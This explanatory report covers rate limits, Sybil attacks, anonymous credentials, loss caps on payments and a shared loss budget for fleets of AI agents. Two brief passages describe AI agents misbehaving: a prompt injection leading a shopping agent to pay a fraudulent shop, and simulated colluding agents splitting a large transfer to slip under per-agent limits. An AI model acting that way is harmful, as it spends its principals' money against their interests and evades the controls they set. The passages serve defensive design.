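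A stricter step would be an *air gap*, meaning no connection to outside networks. According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. But by October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon.

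### Slow misuse, honest bursts and shared quotas

An actor who stays under a rate limit can keep acting until someone notices. At two actions a minute, the token bucket in the earlier example allows more than a million actions a year. The limit helps least when a small amount of misuse is enough to cause harm. The intruder who copied Cloudflare's support cases had access for days, so a limit that stretched the three-minute export to a day might not have prevented the copying.

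Lower limits block more misuse, but they also block honest people on their busiest days. A school that sends a few dozen emails on most days may have to write to every parent when snow closes it. The limit has to be high enough for that day, so a thief who takes over the school's account can send that many emails every day.

Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) announced a limit for Exchange Online, the company's email service for organizations. Each mailbox would be able to send to at most 2,000 recipients outside its organization in any 24-hour period. Someone who emailed 1,000 outside recipients at 6 a.m. and another 1,000 at 8 a.m. could email no more until 6 a.m. the next day. Microsoft wanted to reduce abuse and unfair use of the service, which it had never meant for bulk email.

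Microsoft's planned limit would have counted every recipient of every message, so 100 emails to the same five people would have used up 500 of the 2,000 allowed. It would have treated frequent emails to a few clients the same as messages to hundreds of strangers, whereas Williamson's throttle lets repeated contacts through because they are a sign of normal use.

Microsoft planned to introduce the limit in January 2025 but postponed it to April 2026 after customers objected, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). On 6 January 2026 it dropped the plan, which Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) describes as "canceled indefinitely". The Exchange team, quoted in Petri's *Exchange Online Cancels External Recipient Limit Following Customer Feedback*, said the limit created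 "significant operational challenges", especially because the available bulk email services were too limited. Microsoft had told customers who needed to send more to use another of its services, so the plan depended on an alternative that many of them apparently found inadequate.

Two other limits remain. A mailbox can send to at most 10,000 recipients a day, inside and outside the organization combined, and each organization has a shared daily quota for outside recipients. Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) gives the standard formula for the shared quota:

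**quota = 500 × (paid email licenses)^0.7 + 9,500**

An organization with 100 licenses can send to about 22,060 outside recipients a day. One with 1,000 licenses can send to about 72,450, a little over three times as many. In September Microsoft began reducing the quotas of new customers. They get 10% of the standard quota for their first 30 days and 25% until day 60, while organizations on a free trial get 500 recipients a day instead of 5,000. These rules use how long a customer has had the service and what it has paid as a rough substitute for knowing who the customer is.

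One actor can use up a shared quota and shut everyone else out, a risk that separate limits do not create. Once an organization reaches its quota, Exchange Online blocks further messages to outsiders from all its mailboxes until the rolling total falls. With 100 licenses, three mailboxes sending at their daily maximum are enough to reach the quota, whether a thief has taken them over or the sales department is announcing a product. Under the canceled limit of 2,000 per mailbox, it would have taken twelve.

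Limits on targets have the same weakness. If ten wrong PINs lock an account, anyone who can enter them can lock out its owner. A temporary lock reduces that harm but gives a guesser ten more tries each time it ends.

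## What happens to limits when one actor has many accounts

The token bucket described earlier, with b = 20 and r = 2, allows one account at most 140 actions in an hour. Someone with 500 accounts can take 500 × 140 = 70,000, and no account goes over its limit. For n accounts the bound becomes

**actions in t minutes ≤ n × (b + rt)**

The designer sets b and r, but the actor chooses n. If accounts are free, the limit restrains honest people with one account and hardly affects anyone willing to open more. A tighter limit makes the imbalance worse. Cutting the limit to 14 actions an hour leaves honest users with a tenth of their old allowance, while the actor with many accounts can get back to 70,000 by opening 4,500 more. The same multiplication applies to free trials, votes and anything else that a system hands out per account.

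### Why accounts are hard to keep scarce

The name "Sybil attack" comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur considered an open network in which participants know one another only through messages and no central authority vouches for anyone. To check that two strangers are really two, a participant can only give both of them a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth, and see whether both manage it. Douceur proved that such tests can't keep out extra identities except under two conditions, which he considered unrealistic for a large network:

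- **Everyone has similar resources.** The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine. A party with 500 times that machine's resources can pass as 500 participants.
- **Everyone takes the test at the same moment.** Otherwise one machine can take it again and again under different names, and there is no limit to how many identities it can build up.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one actor from getting many accounts, because an actor that already has enough accepted accounts can use them to vouch for more. A central authority that checks who people are would stop this, but limits were supposed to replace that check.

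In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied how free accounts affect trust. In their model, members of a large population meet at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Anyone can drop a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one, so cheats escape the consequences if others treat newcomers as well as established members. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment for a while, which they call paying dues. They proved that no other stable arrangement does much better when people sometimes make mistakes, so honest newcomers have to accept worse treatment because of cheats.

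Microsoft's new customers start with reduced email quotas and have to wait for higher ones. Waiting is a weak deterrent, though, because 500 accounts can all age at the same time.

Friedman and Resnick also discussed two alternatives that people have since tried. A system can charge for each name, or an intermediary can give each person a single pseudonym that nobody can replace or trace back to the person.

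### Ticket limits and the brokers' accounts

People who resell concert tickets have a reason to get around account limits, because each extra account can earn them money. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. According to the FTC, Ticketmaster enforces its limits by checking that purchases come from verifiable accounts with their own credit cards and internet addresses, and it sometimes sends a code to the buyer's phone. The FTC alleges that the broker got past these checks with thousands of accounts, some fictitious and some bought from other people, along with thousands of card numbers, disguised internet addresses and equipment that received the phone codes. It allegedly bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and resold some for about $64 million.

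The FTC has brought similar cases against other brokers. In July 2026 it settled with Elite Events, which it had accused of exceeding ticket limits at more than 2,400 events. In October the Justice Department and the FTC sued REPS & Co., a San Diego broker, as Giacomazzo (2026) reported in *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*. The table gives the alleged purchases for four concerts.

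| Concert | Broker | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift, March 2023 | Key Investment Group | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Bruce Springsteen, September 2023 | Key Investment Group | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Metallica, at Virginia Tech | Elite Events | 75 | 277 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Beyoncé, Kansas City, 2023 | REPS & Co. | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 | not reported |

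At the Swift and Metallica concerts, the average was below the limit, so every account could have obeyed it. The Springsteen average was above four, so extra accounts can't be the whole explanation there.

Elite Events allegedly had hundreds of agents buying tickets, many of them abroad. If these agents were people buying by hand, even a perfect test of whether a buyer is human would have let them through. Key Investment Group argued that the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) doesn't apply to it because it used no bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument on 29 April, because the act forbids "any person" to get around a ticket seller's controls.

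That ruling only allows the case to continue. The judge had to assume at this stage that the FTC's allegations were true, and whether they are is still undecided. The opinion also puts the purchases at more than 107,265 tickets, much lower than the FTC's figure for the same dates, and doesn't explain the difference. The brokers have their own suit challenging the enforcement action on constitutional grounds. The latest entry in Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*, from 11 May 2026, concerns the FTC's request that the judge reconsider his refusal to dismiss that suit.

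Key Investment Group also says that Ticketmaster encouraged its buying, a question the judge left for later. The FTC has itself accused Ticketmaster of letting brokers exceed its limits. It alleges that an internal review found five brokers controlling 6,345 accounts, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics*. In September 2026 a judge ruled that Ticketmaster must face the suit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). If the allegation is true, some of these limits failed because the company had little interest in enforcing them, which better technology would not have fixed.

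The Elite Events settlement closes the gap by restricting the company's two owners by name. They may not use multiple accounts to get around ticket limits, or pay for tickets from an account in anyone else's name. The order also imposes more than $10.7 million in penalties, of which they will pay $300,000 because they can't afford the rest.

### Charging for each account or action

Charging for accounts would reduce how many each actor has, but honest users would have to pay too. REPS & Co. allegedly made $833,323 from the Beyoncé concert, or about $641 per account. A fee would have to be higher than that to make this one event unprofitable, and few fans would pay that much to join the queue.

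*Proof of work* charges the user's computer instead of the user. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 as a way to reduce junk email. In the common version, the sender must find a number that, combined with the message and put through a hash function, gives a result starting with k zero bits. A hash function turns any data into a short string that looks random, so the only known method is to try one number after another:

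**expected attempts = 2ᵏ**

With k = 20, the sender needs about a million attempts to find an answer, while the receiver needs only one to check it. This work takes little time for someone sending a few emails, but the time adds up for someone sending millions.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected that spammers could use large numbers of hijacked computers, so a puzzle hard enough to deter them would also burden honest senders. Specialized hardware makes this worse. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it solves hash puzzles between a thousand and ten million times faster than an honest user's device. If a puzzle takes an ordinary laptop ten seconds, hardware 10,000 times faster solves it in a millisecond. The attacker can then create 10,000 accounts in the time an honest user needs for one, which is an example of Douceur's problem of unequal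 resources.

Many companies ask for a phone number instead, but one number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much this saves an attacker. Suppose a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account has a further cost c that nothing can share. Then g accounts cost

**K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c**

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a number costs $1, supports five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents, 500 accounts cost 100 × $1 + 500 × $0.10 = $150. A designer who assumed one number per account would expect $550. With published prices for phone verification, the true cost was between 1.6 and 4.3 times lower than that assumption implies.

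Capping the number of accounts per phone number can remove the saving from using one number for many accounts, without raising the price for someone who wants only one. In 2023, the anonymity network Tor loosened a similar cap, letting each network address host eight relays instead of two. In the paper's model, this made it 8% to 72% cheaper to gain control of a quarter of one part of the network, depending on the price of addresses relative to relays.

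### When the cost keeps growing and when it fades

A one-off payment also deters an actor less the longer it plans to keep its accounts. If an account costs $10 to open and nothing to keep, 500 accounts cost $5,000, which is about 83 cents per account per month over one year and 8 cents over ten. If each account instead cost $10 every month, the same 500 accounts would cost $60,000 in the first year and in every year after that.

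Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, turned this difference into a theorem. They define C(s, T) as the least one party must spend to have the influence of s separate participants for T periods. Consider a resource with four properties:

- The party can divide it among accounts.
- Total influence depends only on the total amount, however the party divides it.
- It still works in the next period without a new payment.
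- The party can move it from one account to another.

Mining hardware and money held as a stake in a cryptocurrency both fit. The party buys enough for s accounts once, at a cost of r per account, and keeps using it. If h(s, T) is the cost of coordinating the accounts, then

**C(s, T) ≤ s × r + h(s, T)**

Dividing the total cost by sT gives the cost per account per period, r/T + h/(sT). The first term shrinks as T grows. The theorem assumes that the coordination cost h grows more slowly than sT, so the second term also shrinks when s and T both grow. The total cost therefore grows more slowly than sT.

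The opposite result needs a resource that each account must supply for itself, at a limited rate, and that nobody can transfer or save for later. Then each of the s accounts has to spend at least r in each of the T periods, so

**C(s, T) ≥ r × s × T**

Proof of work requires both hardware, which can be reused, and electricity, which is used up.

The proofs are short because their conclusions follow almost directly from the definitions. It is harder to say whether anything real meets the second definition. The paper's candidates include a person's live attention and a device that can prove which hardware it is, but the paper concedes that people can hire others, sell verified accounts or rent out devices. For example, a ticket broker who hires people to buy tickets must pay them for every hour they work, so the cost does keep growing, but the broker will pay it as long as the tickets earn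 more. A limit attached only to an account doesn't meet the definition, because an actor can get around it by opening more accounts.

The first result has a gap too, because it counts only new spending. Money held as a stake for a year could have earned interest, and hardware wears out. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from the same group, acknowledges that how the cost grows depends on the cost of keeping the resource as well as on whether it can be reused.

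That paper proposes sending every account a fresh challenge in each period, with a short deadline. A person or a program may answer, because the defense relies on how many challenges one person or one running model can answer in time. In 600 trials, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 97% to 100% of the challenges right, but each could answer fewer than ten per period. At five answers per period, 500 accounts would need 100 copies of the model running at once. Newer models may be faster, and anyone can rent more copies, so the challenges raise the price of extra accounts but don't rule them out.

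*Beyond Identity Creation*, the group's November paper, uses a calculation that parallel hardware can't speed up. At the start of each period, the system publishes a random value. Every account must combine it with its own key, run the calculation and send the result before a shared deadline. Nobody can start early, use one result for two accounts or do the work for different accounts at different times, which meets Douceur's requirement of simultaneous tests. The fastest ordinary processors gain only a factor of 2 to 8 in speed, and a hypothetical custom chip about 28. With a factor of 8, keeping 500 accounts active takes about 63 processors running at the same time. But Maleki and colleagues put the cost of renting processors at less than one cent per account per month, or under $5 for 500 accounts, which would not deter a ticket broker. The scheme seems more useful for networks in which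 an attacker needs very many identities active at once.

### Rate limits on people the site cannot recognize

A site that could recognize each person could apply its limits to people instead of accounts. Sites try to recognize people by their network addresses and browser details, but the same information lets sites track them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that this information is also becoming less useful. AI agents from one company run on the same software in the same data centers, so honest and malicious users look alike. If a site blocks the source of an attack, it may also block everyone else who uses that company's agent.

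*Privacy Pass* is a protocol for limiting users without recognizing them. It relies on an *attester*, which vouches for users, and an *issuer*, which signs their tokens. The company that runs an AI agent could be the attester and allow each customer, for example, 100 tokens an hour.

1. The user logs in to the attester, which confirms that the user still has tokens left to claim.
2. The user's software picks a long random number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer.
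3. The issuer signs it without being able to see the number underneath.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature together are the token.
5. To make a request, the software sends the token to the site. The site checks the signature and makes sure that it has never seen the number before.

Step 4 sounds impossible, but with RSA, a widely used signature method, it takes only a little algebra. The issuer signs a value by raising it to a secret power d, and anyone can undo that by raising the result to a public power e, with all arithmetic done modulo a large number N. Let m stand for the number to sign. The software picks a random r and sends m × rᵉ. The issuer's signature on that is

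**(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod N)**

The software divides by r to get mᵈ, the signature on m. The issuer saw only m × rᵉ, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know r, so it can't match the token to the user when a site receives it. Real versions add formatting that this description leaves out. A site may still be able to connect visits through network addresses, cookies or timing.

Privacy Pass already handles about billions of tokens a day at Cloudflare, mostly for services that hide their users' network addresses. But single-use tokens have three weaknesses as a rate limit. Issuing a thousand of them takes about 500 kilobytes of messages. A limit of 100 requests per site requires 100 separate tokens for each site, because two sites that received the same token could tell they had the same visitor. And nobody can cancel a token, so a site that catches a user attacking it can refuse that request,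 but the user can still use the rest.

### ARC and ACT

Two newer designs give the user one credential that works many times. With an *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential* (ARC), the user's software can make up to N requests at each site that accepts the credential. With each request, it sends a proof that it holds a valid credential and that the request is one of the N allowed. The proof doesn't reveal which credential the software holds, so the site can't link one request to another.

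*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential has a hidden balance, and the software proves that the balance is high enough without revealing it. The site then returns a new credential with a lower balance. The site can deduct more for a suspicious request, or return no credential, which ends the user's access.

| | Single-use tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
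| Messages to issue 1,000 uses | about 500 kilobytes | 672 bytes | 317 bytes |
| Data the user sends with each request | 300 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No, each needs the credential returned by the last |
| Cutting off a user early | No | No | Yes |

The sizes come from Cloudflare's own tests, in which the single-use tokens were RSA ones. ARC and ACT are quick to issue but slower to check. Issuing and checking 1,000 tokens took the server about 156 milliseconds with another kind of single-use token and about 741 with ARC, almost all of it for checking. The slower checking could matter to a site under attack, which would have to check a flood of requests.

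Each design lacks something the other has, so Cloudflare suggests combining them. A user would show a site an ARC credential once and receive an ACT credential in return. The site could then reduce the user's balance as a pattern of misuse emerged. In both designs the issuer and the site must share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites that use Cloudflare.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has standardized Privacy Pass with single-use tokens. The two newer designs, ARC and ACT, are earlier in the standards process. By April 2026 the Privacy Pass working group had adopted ARC in two drafts, which *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites. ACT was still a candidate for adoption when Cloudflare described it in October 2025. Six months later, the company called both designs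 primitives it was helping to develop and explore.

### Someone still has to count people

All of these designs limit what each credential can do, so somebody has to stop one person from collecting many of them. If an attester hands out credentials freely and each allows 140 actions an hour, a party with 500 of them is back to 70,000 actions an hour. Cloudflare says the attester's reputation is at stake, since issuers can stop trusting an attester that lets too many tokens through.

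Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to handle this for automated programs. A program registers with an attester, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a $100 payment. The program can then prove to any site that it has registered, without saying who it is, and receive an ARC credential. The proof contains a code computed from the site's domain name and the current time window. The same registration always produces the same code for a given site and window, so the site can refuse it a second credential. Codes from different sites don't match.

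They admit that a bot can still get several credentials if registration is cheap and the standards are low. Anonymity also makes some misuse harder to notice. A site may suspect that 500 accounts behaving identically have one owner, but it can't see such a pattern in requests that nobody can link. Their paper is an individual proposal that has had little security analysis so far, and it was set to expire on 10 October 2026.

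*STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) uses protected hardware on the site's own servers to check anonymous users about 28 times faster than ARC. It guarantees that nobody can make more than K requests per period for each registration. The design leaves Sybil attacks out of scope and explicitly assumes that a robust identity check at registration stops people from registering twice.

These systems protect privacy better than showing a passport to every website. The attester may know who the user is, but it doesn't have to learn which sites the user visits, and the sites don't have to learn who is visiting. However, another party still has to check identity, and the limit can be no better than that check.

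### Cloudflare's case against sorting bots from humans

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (April 2026) argues that sites ask the wrong question when they try to tell people from programs. "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," it says. An assistant that books concert tickets for someone does what that person would otherwise have done by hand. A site needs to know whether a request is part of an attack, or whether a crawler's load is worth the visitors it brings, and neither answer depends on whether a person or a program sent the request. The brokers' hired ticket buyers would also support this argument, although Cloudflare doesn't use them as an example. Cloudflare still considers detecting automation essential.

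Cloudflare would treat large crawlers differently from people and the assistants acting for them. Crawler operators usually don't need anonymity, so they can sign their requests and accept responsibility for them. People and their assistants each make fewer requests and have more reason to stay anonymous, so they could use credentials like ARC and ACT.

The difficulty, according to Cloudflare, is that access to the web can't easily be decentralized, anonymous and accountable at the same time. Each pair gives up something:

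- **Decentralized and anonymous:** a user whom a site blocks can return with a new account. This is how most of the web works now.
- **Decentralized and accountable:** users log in through an account elsewhere, and the company behind that account learns where they go.
- **Anonymous and accountable:** somebody has to set rules for the credentials and enforce them. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that achieves both for the same user.

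Cloudflare argues this from experience and offers no proof. Douceur's result supports part of the argument, since without any authority a blocked party can always return under another name. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against bots and already accepts Privacy Pass tokens on a large scale.

Cloudflare acknowledges that a system that can prove a user solved a challenge can also prove that the user has an Apple or Google account, and that sites could start turning away everyone without one. Its test is whether anyone, anywhere, could still build their own device and browser and use them to access the web. Cloudflare says the work should stop if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable proof.

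To avoid that, Cloudflare wants many independent issuers, with each site choosing which to trust, but admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to build this. Sites have no way to tell each other that an issuer's tokens come from badly behaved users, which makes it hard for a new issuer to earn trust. Having more issuers also weakens the limit. If a site accepts ten issuers, and each gives every person one credential that allows 140 actions an hour, someone who registers with all ten can take 1,400 actions an hour. To prevent that, the issuers would have to compare their users or rely on a *proof of personhood* system that gives each human exactly one credential.

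## Caps on how much can be lost

A rate limit counts a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment as one action each. When the harm is lost money, a system can instead add up the amounts and refuse any payment that would take the total over a maximum, as a cash machine does with its daily limit. This *loss cap* sets the damage bound directly, so nobody has to estimate how fast a thief can act or how soon someone will notice. The designer still has to decide whose payments to add together and over what period.

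### Brazil's limits on Pix transfers

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. Identity checks can't protect a customer forced by a robber to send money, because the sender is the account's owner. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2022), a set of slides for the institutions that use Pix, lists coercion among the reasons a customer might dispute a payment.

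Under Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 142* (2021), an account can send other individuals a total of at most R$1,000 (about $184 at the September 2025 exchange rate) between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cap covers Pix and several other kinds of transfer, with a separate total for each payment scheme. A customer can ask for a higher limit or register payees who may receive more, but either change takes at least 24 hours if requested electronically, so a robber can't get the cap lifted in one night.

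The average Pix payment in 2022 was R$407, so the R$1,000 nightly cap allows two average payments. That seems a modest burden for most people, although the average includes daytime payments and payments to businesses. The cap also resets each night, so someone with lasting access to an account could take R$30,000 in a month, and more during the day, when limits are usually higher.

Pix also used to limit the size of each transfer. The central bank dropped that limit in January 2023 on the advice of the Pix forum. ABCD Jornal's *Limite de transação deixa de existir e horário noturno é flexibilizado* (2023) explains that the limit had little effect because a customer could make several transfers of the maximum size. Only a cap on the total prevents this practice, called *order splitting*.

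In September 2025 the central bank nevertheless introduced a new limit of R$15,000 per transfer for some institutions. Vixio's *Brazil's New Payment Rules Raise Compliance Stakes For Banks And Fintechs* cites reports that attackers had just used an IT supplier's valid credentials to steal $130 million through Sinqia, a company that connects 24 banks to Pix. Ayres's *Brazil's central bank enhances security of the financial system* quotes the central bank's governor, Gabriel Galípolo, as saying that 99% of corporate transfers were below the limit and that the limit would force attackers to make more transfers.

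Stealing $130 million at R$15,000 per transfer would take about 47,000 transfers. A burst that large should be easier to notice than a few huge payments, but software can send transfers quickly, and this limit doesn't cap their total. It protects a bank only if someone is watching the transfers or another limit applies.

The limit covers payment institutions that lack the central bank's authorization and institutions that connect to the financial network through an outside IT provider. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025) sets out how institutions in the second group can become exempt. The central bank must accredit the provider, and an independent auditor must confirm, among other things, that the institution does not share its signing keys with the provider. The central bank thus uses the cap as a substitute for security it has not yet been able to confirm.

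### Payment tokens for AI agents

If an AI agent shops for someone and pays by handing over a card number, anyone who copies the number can try to spend up to the card's limit at any shop. The payments company Stripe offers a narrower credential, the *shared payment token*, described in its *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The agent collects the buyer's payment details and creates a token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The token never reveals the card number, and the agent can revoke it at any time.

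Suppose an agent creates a token that lets a shoe shop charge up to $80 and expires in an hour. The shop can't charge $800, and a thief who copies the token can't spend it at another shop, because Stripe grants it only to the named seller's account. The token's record lists the amount charged so far alongside the maximum, according to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*. In March 2026, the payment companies Affirm and Klarna said they were using these tokens (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

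These limits protect the buyer from the seller and from thieves, but much less from the agent. The agent sets the maximum to match the price of the purchase. If a prompt injection causes it to buy from a fraudulent shop, it can create a valid token for that shop at whatever price the shop charges. Each token also has its own maximum, so ten $80 tokens allow $800 of spending. To limit a misled agent, the buyer needs a cap on total spending that the agent cannot change.

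### The 2024 exploit of the Ronin bridge

Ronin is a blockchain network built around the game Axie Infinity. Its *bridge* holds cryptocurrency on another blockchain, Ethereum, while the owners use equivalent tokens on Ronin. In March 2022 thieves used five of the keys that approve withdrawals to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth about a dollar), together worth more than $600 million.

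Ronin reopened the bridge later that year with a new limit of $50 million a day and new human review of withdrawals of $10 million or more. Ronin's *Withdrawal limits* now lists limits for each token, and an older copy of the documentation has the same figures for ETH and USDC. The table compares these limits with the two incidents.

| | ETH | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Human review required from | 4,000 | 2 million |
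| Daily limit on withdrawals without review | 4,500 | 2.5 million |
| Taken in August 2024 | about 3,996 | about 2 million |
| Taken in March 2022 | 173,600 | 25.5 million |
| Days needed to take the 2022 amount under the daily limit | 39 | 11 |

On 6 August 2024 an upgrade introduced a fault that made the Ronin bridge misread how many operators had to approve a withdrawal. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that someone withdrew the ETH at 9:37 a.m. UTC and the USDC at 10:11. Ronin paused the bridge four minutes later. The hackers were *white hats*, who expose flaws without meaning to profit from theft. They returned everything and received a $500,000 reward.

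The bridge held more than $850 million at the time. Ronin said that its limit had "effectively prevented further damage". The ETH withdrawal supports this, since it was just below the 4,000 ETH that would have required human review. The limit apparently kept working after the approval check had failed, because it depends on the amount and not on who approved the withdrawal.

After these two withdrawals, the daily limits allowed only about 504 ETH and 500,000 USDC more to be withdrawn. At that morning's prices, the full daily limits for both tokens came to about $13.5 million, or 1.6% of what the bridge held. Other tokens had their own limits, so the most anyone could have taken in a day was higher.

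The amount of money the limit saved is harder to establish, because the white hats, who gave the money back, might have stopped anyway, and Ronin was describing its own safeguard. A daily limit only delays an attacker, who can return the next day unless somebody has paused the bridge. Under the 2022 rules, an administrator could reset the daily limit early, so the cap also depended on keeping the administrator's access secure.

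### A shared budget for many agents

Ronin's daily limits cover everyone who withdraws from the bridge. A company that runs many AI agents might cap each agent instead, but the total can then far exceed what it intended. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) give the example of fifty purchasing agents. Each buys one kind of product and can place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company is willing to risk $250,000 a day. On most days only a few agents buy anything, but a warning of rising prices could lead all of them to buy at once, and one permitted order from each could commit as much as $2.5 million.

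If the company divided its $250,000 equally, each agent could risk only $5,000, even on days when the other agents bought nothing. Mohammadi instead proposes a shared account, the *irreversibility budget*, which tracks the losses the company could not recover. Software outside the agents' control charges each action to this account before it happens.

The charge is the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and other attempts at recovery. Nobody knows this loss in advance, so the software uses a high estimate. In the paper's simulation, the company recovers an average of 75% of an order's value, v, and 95% of the time it loses no more than 52%. The charge is therefore

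**c = 0.52 × v**

A $20,000 order loses $5,000 on average and uses $10,400 of the budget. A canceled draft order would use much less, and a signed long-term contract would use more. JASON's risk tokens also based the charge for access on its risk, but here the agent has no say in the charge. A trusted registry classifies each action based on the tool and the request, and it charges anything it doesn't recognize at the highest rate that could apply.

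Each charge counts against three ledgers, one for the agent, one for the workflow it is part of, and one for the owner of the whole fleet. The action can go ahead only if, in every ledger,

**amount reserved + amount committed + c ≤ budget**

The table shows a made-up example in which an agent wants to place a $20,000 order.

| Ledger | Budget | Already reserved or committed | Total with this order | Within budget? |
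|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,400 | Yes |
| Workflow | $100,000 | $60,000 | $70,400 | Yes |
| Owner | $250,000 | $245,000 | $255,400 | No |

The software refuses the order because of the owner's ledger, although the agent and its workflow both have room. If all three ledgers had room, the order would go through these steps:

1. The software reserves $10,400 in all three ledgers in a single operation.
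2. The agent places the order.
3. If the order goes through, the software marks the $10,400 as committed. If someone cancels the order, it releases the reservation.

The money has to be reserved before an order is placed because agents act at the same time. If the owner's ledger had $12,000 left, two agents could each check the balance, see enough for a $10,400 charge and place their orders. Reserving the money as part of the check makes the second agent's request fail.

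### What the shared budget achieved in simulation

Mohammadi simulated the fifty agents 300 times, with 1,000 time steps in each run. Each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase in 950 of the steps, but a market event raised the chance to 5% for the other 50. That gives about 24 proposals per run in the calm steps and 125 during the event. A typical order was worth about $15,000.

The company's losses exceeded its $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs with separate limits on each agent, averaging 2.4 times that amount, but never exceeded it with the shared budget. The table gives average losses as a multiple of the tolerance.

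| Control | Agents | Loss ÷ tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 50 | 2.4 |
| Separate limits | 200 | 9.7 |
| Separate limits | 1,000 | 48 |
| Shared budget | 10 to 1,000 | about 0.48 |
| Circuit breaker, no delay | 50 | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker, 50-step delay | 50 | 2.2 |

The factor of 48 arises partly because the simulation kept the tolerance at $250,000 as the fleet grew, so twenty times as many agents caused about twenty times the loss. A real company with 1,000 agents would probably accept more risk, but without a shared budget it would still have to lower each agent's limit whenever it added agents.

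Each order uses up budget equal to 0.52 of its value but loses only 0.25 of its value on average, so using the full budget results in an average loss of 0.25/0.52 ≈ 0.48 of the tolerance.

A *circuit breaker* stops all the agents once their observed losses reach the tolerance. (Ronin also calls its withdrawal limits circuit breakers, but those block a withdrawal before it happens.) With instant information, the breaker kept losses to only 3% over the tolerance. When its information was 50 steps old, the whole burst could pass before the breaker reacted, and it did little better than separate limits.

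In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass their individual limits. Under separate limits, the full amount got through and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 however small the orders were, because each order uses budget in proportion to its value. Two $10,000 orders use $5,200 each, for a total of $10,400, the same as one $20,000 order.

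This result is weaker than it appears because the charge is based on the assumption that the company can recover as much from these transfers as from ordinary purchases. If a thief kept all $459,000, the loss would be well above the $250,000 tolerance. At the usual charge, the transfers would also use about 95% of the budget and leave almost nothing for honest agents. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount transferred to $200,000.

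### What the company gives up

When the budget equaled the tolerance, the simulated company made all its routine purchases before the burst but only 14% of the purchases its agents proposed during the burst. Some of the refused purchases may have been good, since buying before a price rise can save money. Once the burst had used up the budget, even routine orders had to wait for the next period.

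A larger budget allows more purchases but weakens the protection. With the budget set at twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. The average loss with a full budget would be 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 of the tolerance, so a run slightly worse than average would exceed it.

Two changes recovered much of the lost business without raising the budget. When one workflow misbehaved, giving each workflow its own smaller budget let a neighboring workflow complete 89% of its work instead of 48%. In another test, letting someone approve a limited number of extra orders restored 93% of activity after the burst but added $75,000 of exposure, which the simulation recorded separately as approved risk. Such approvals depend on careful reviewers, but Claude Code's users approved nearly every request they saw.

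The length of the budget period also matters. When someone spread a campaign of transfers over three periods, a budget that reset each period let 72% of it through. A longer period would catch slow campaigns better, but a burst early in the period could then stop work for longer.

### When real losses exceed the budget

The ledgers limit the total of the charges, and real losses stay within that limit only if the charges are high enough. In the simulation, Mohammadi set the charges using the same assumptions that generated the losses, so the perfect result across 300 runs partly reflects how the test was built. The paper acknowledges that this makes the budget look safer. It tests several ways in which the charges could be wrong:

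- **Charges too low:** at half the correct charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. This is close to the result for a doubled budget, since both changes let through twice as much value.
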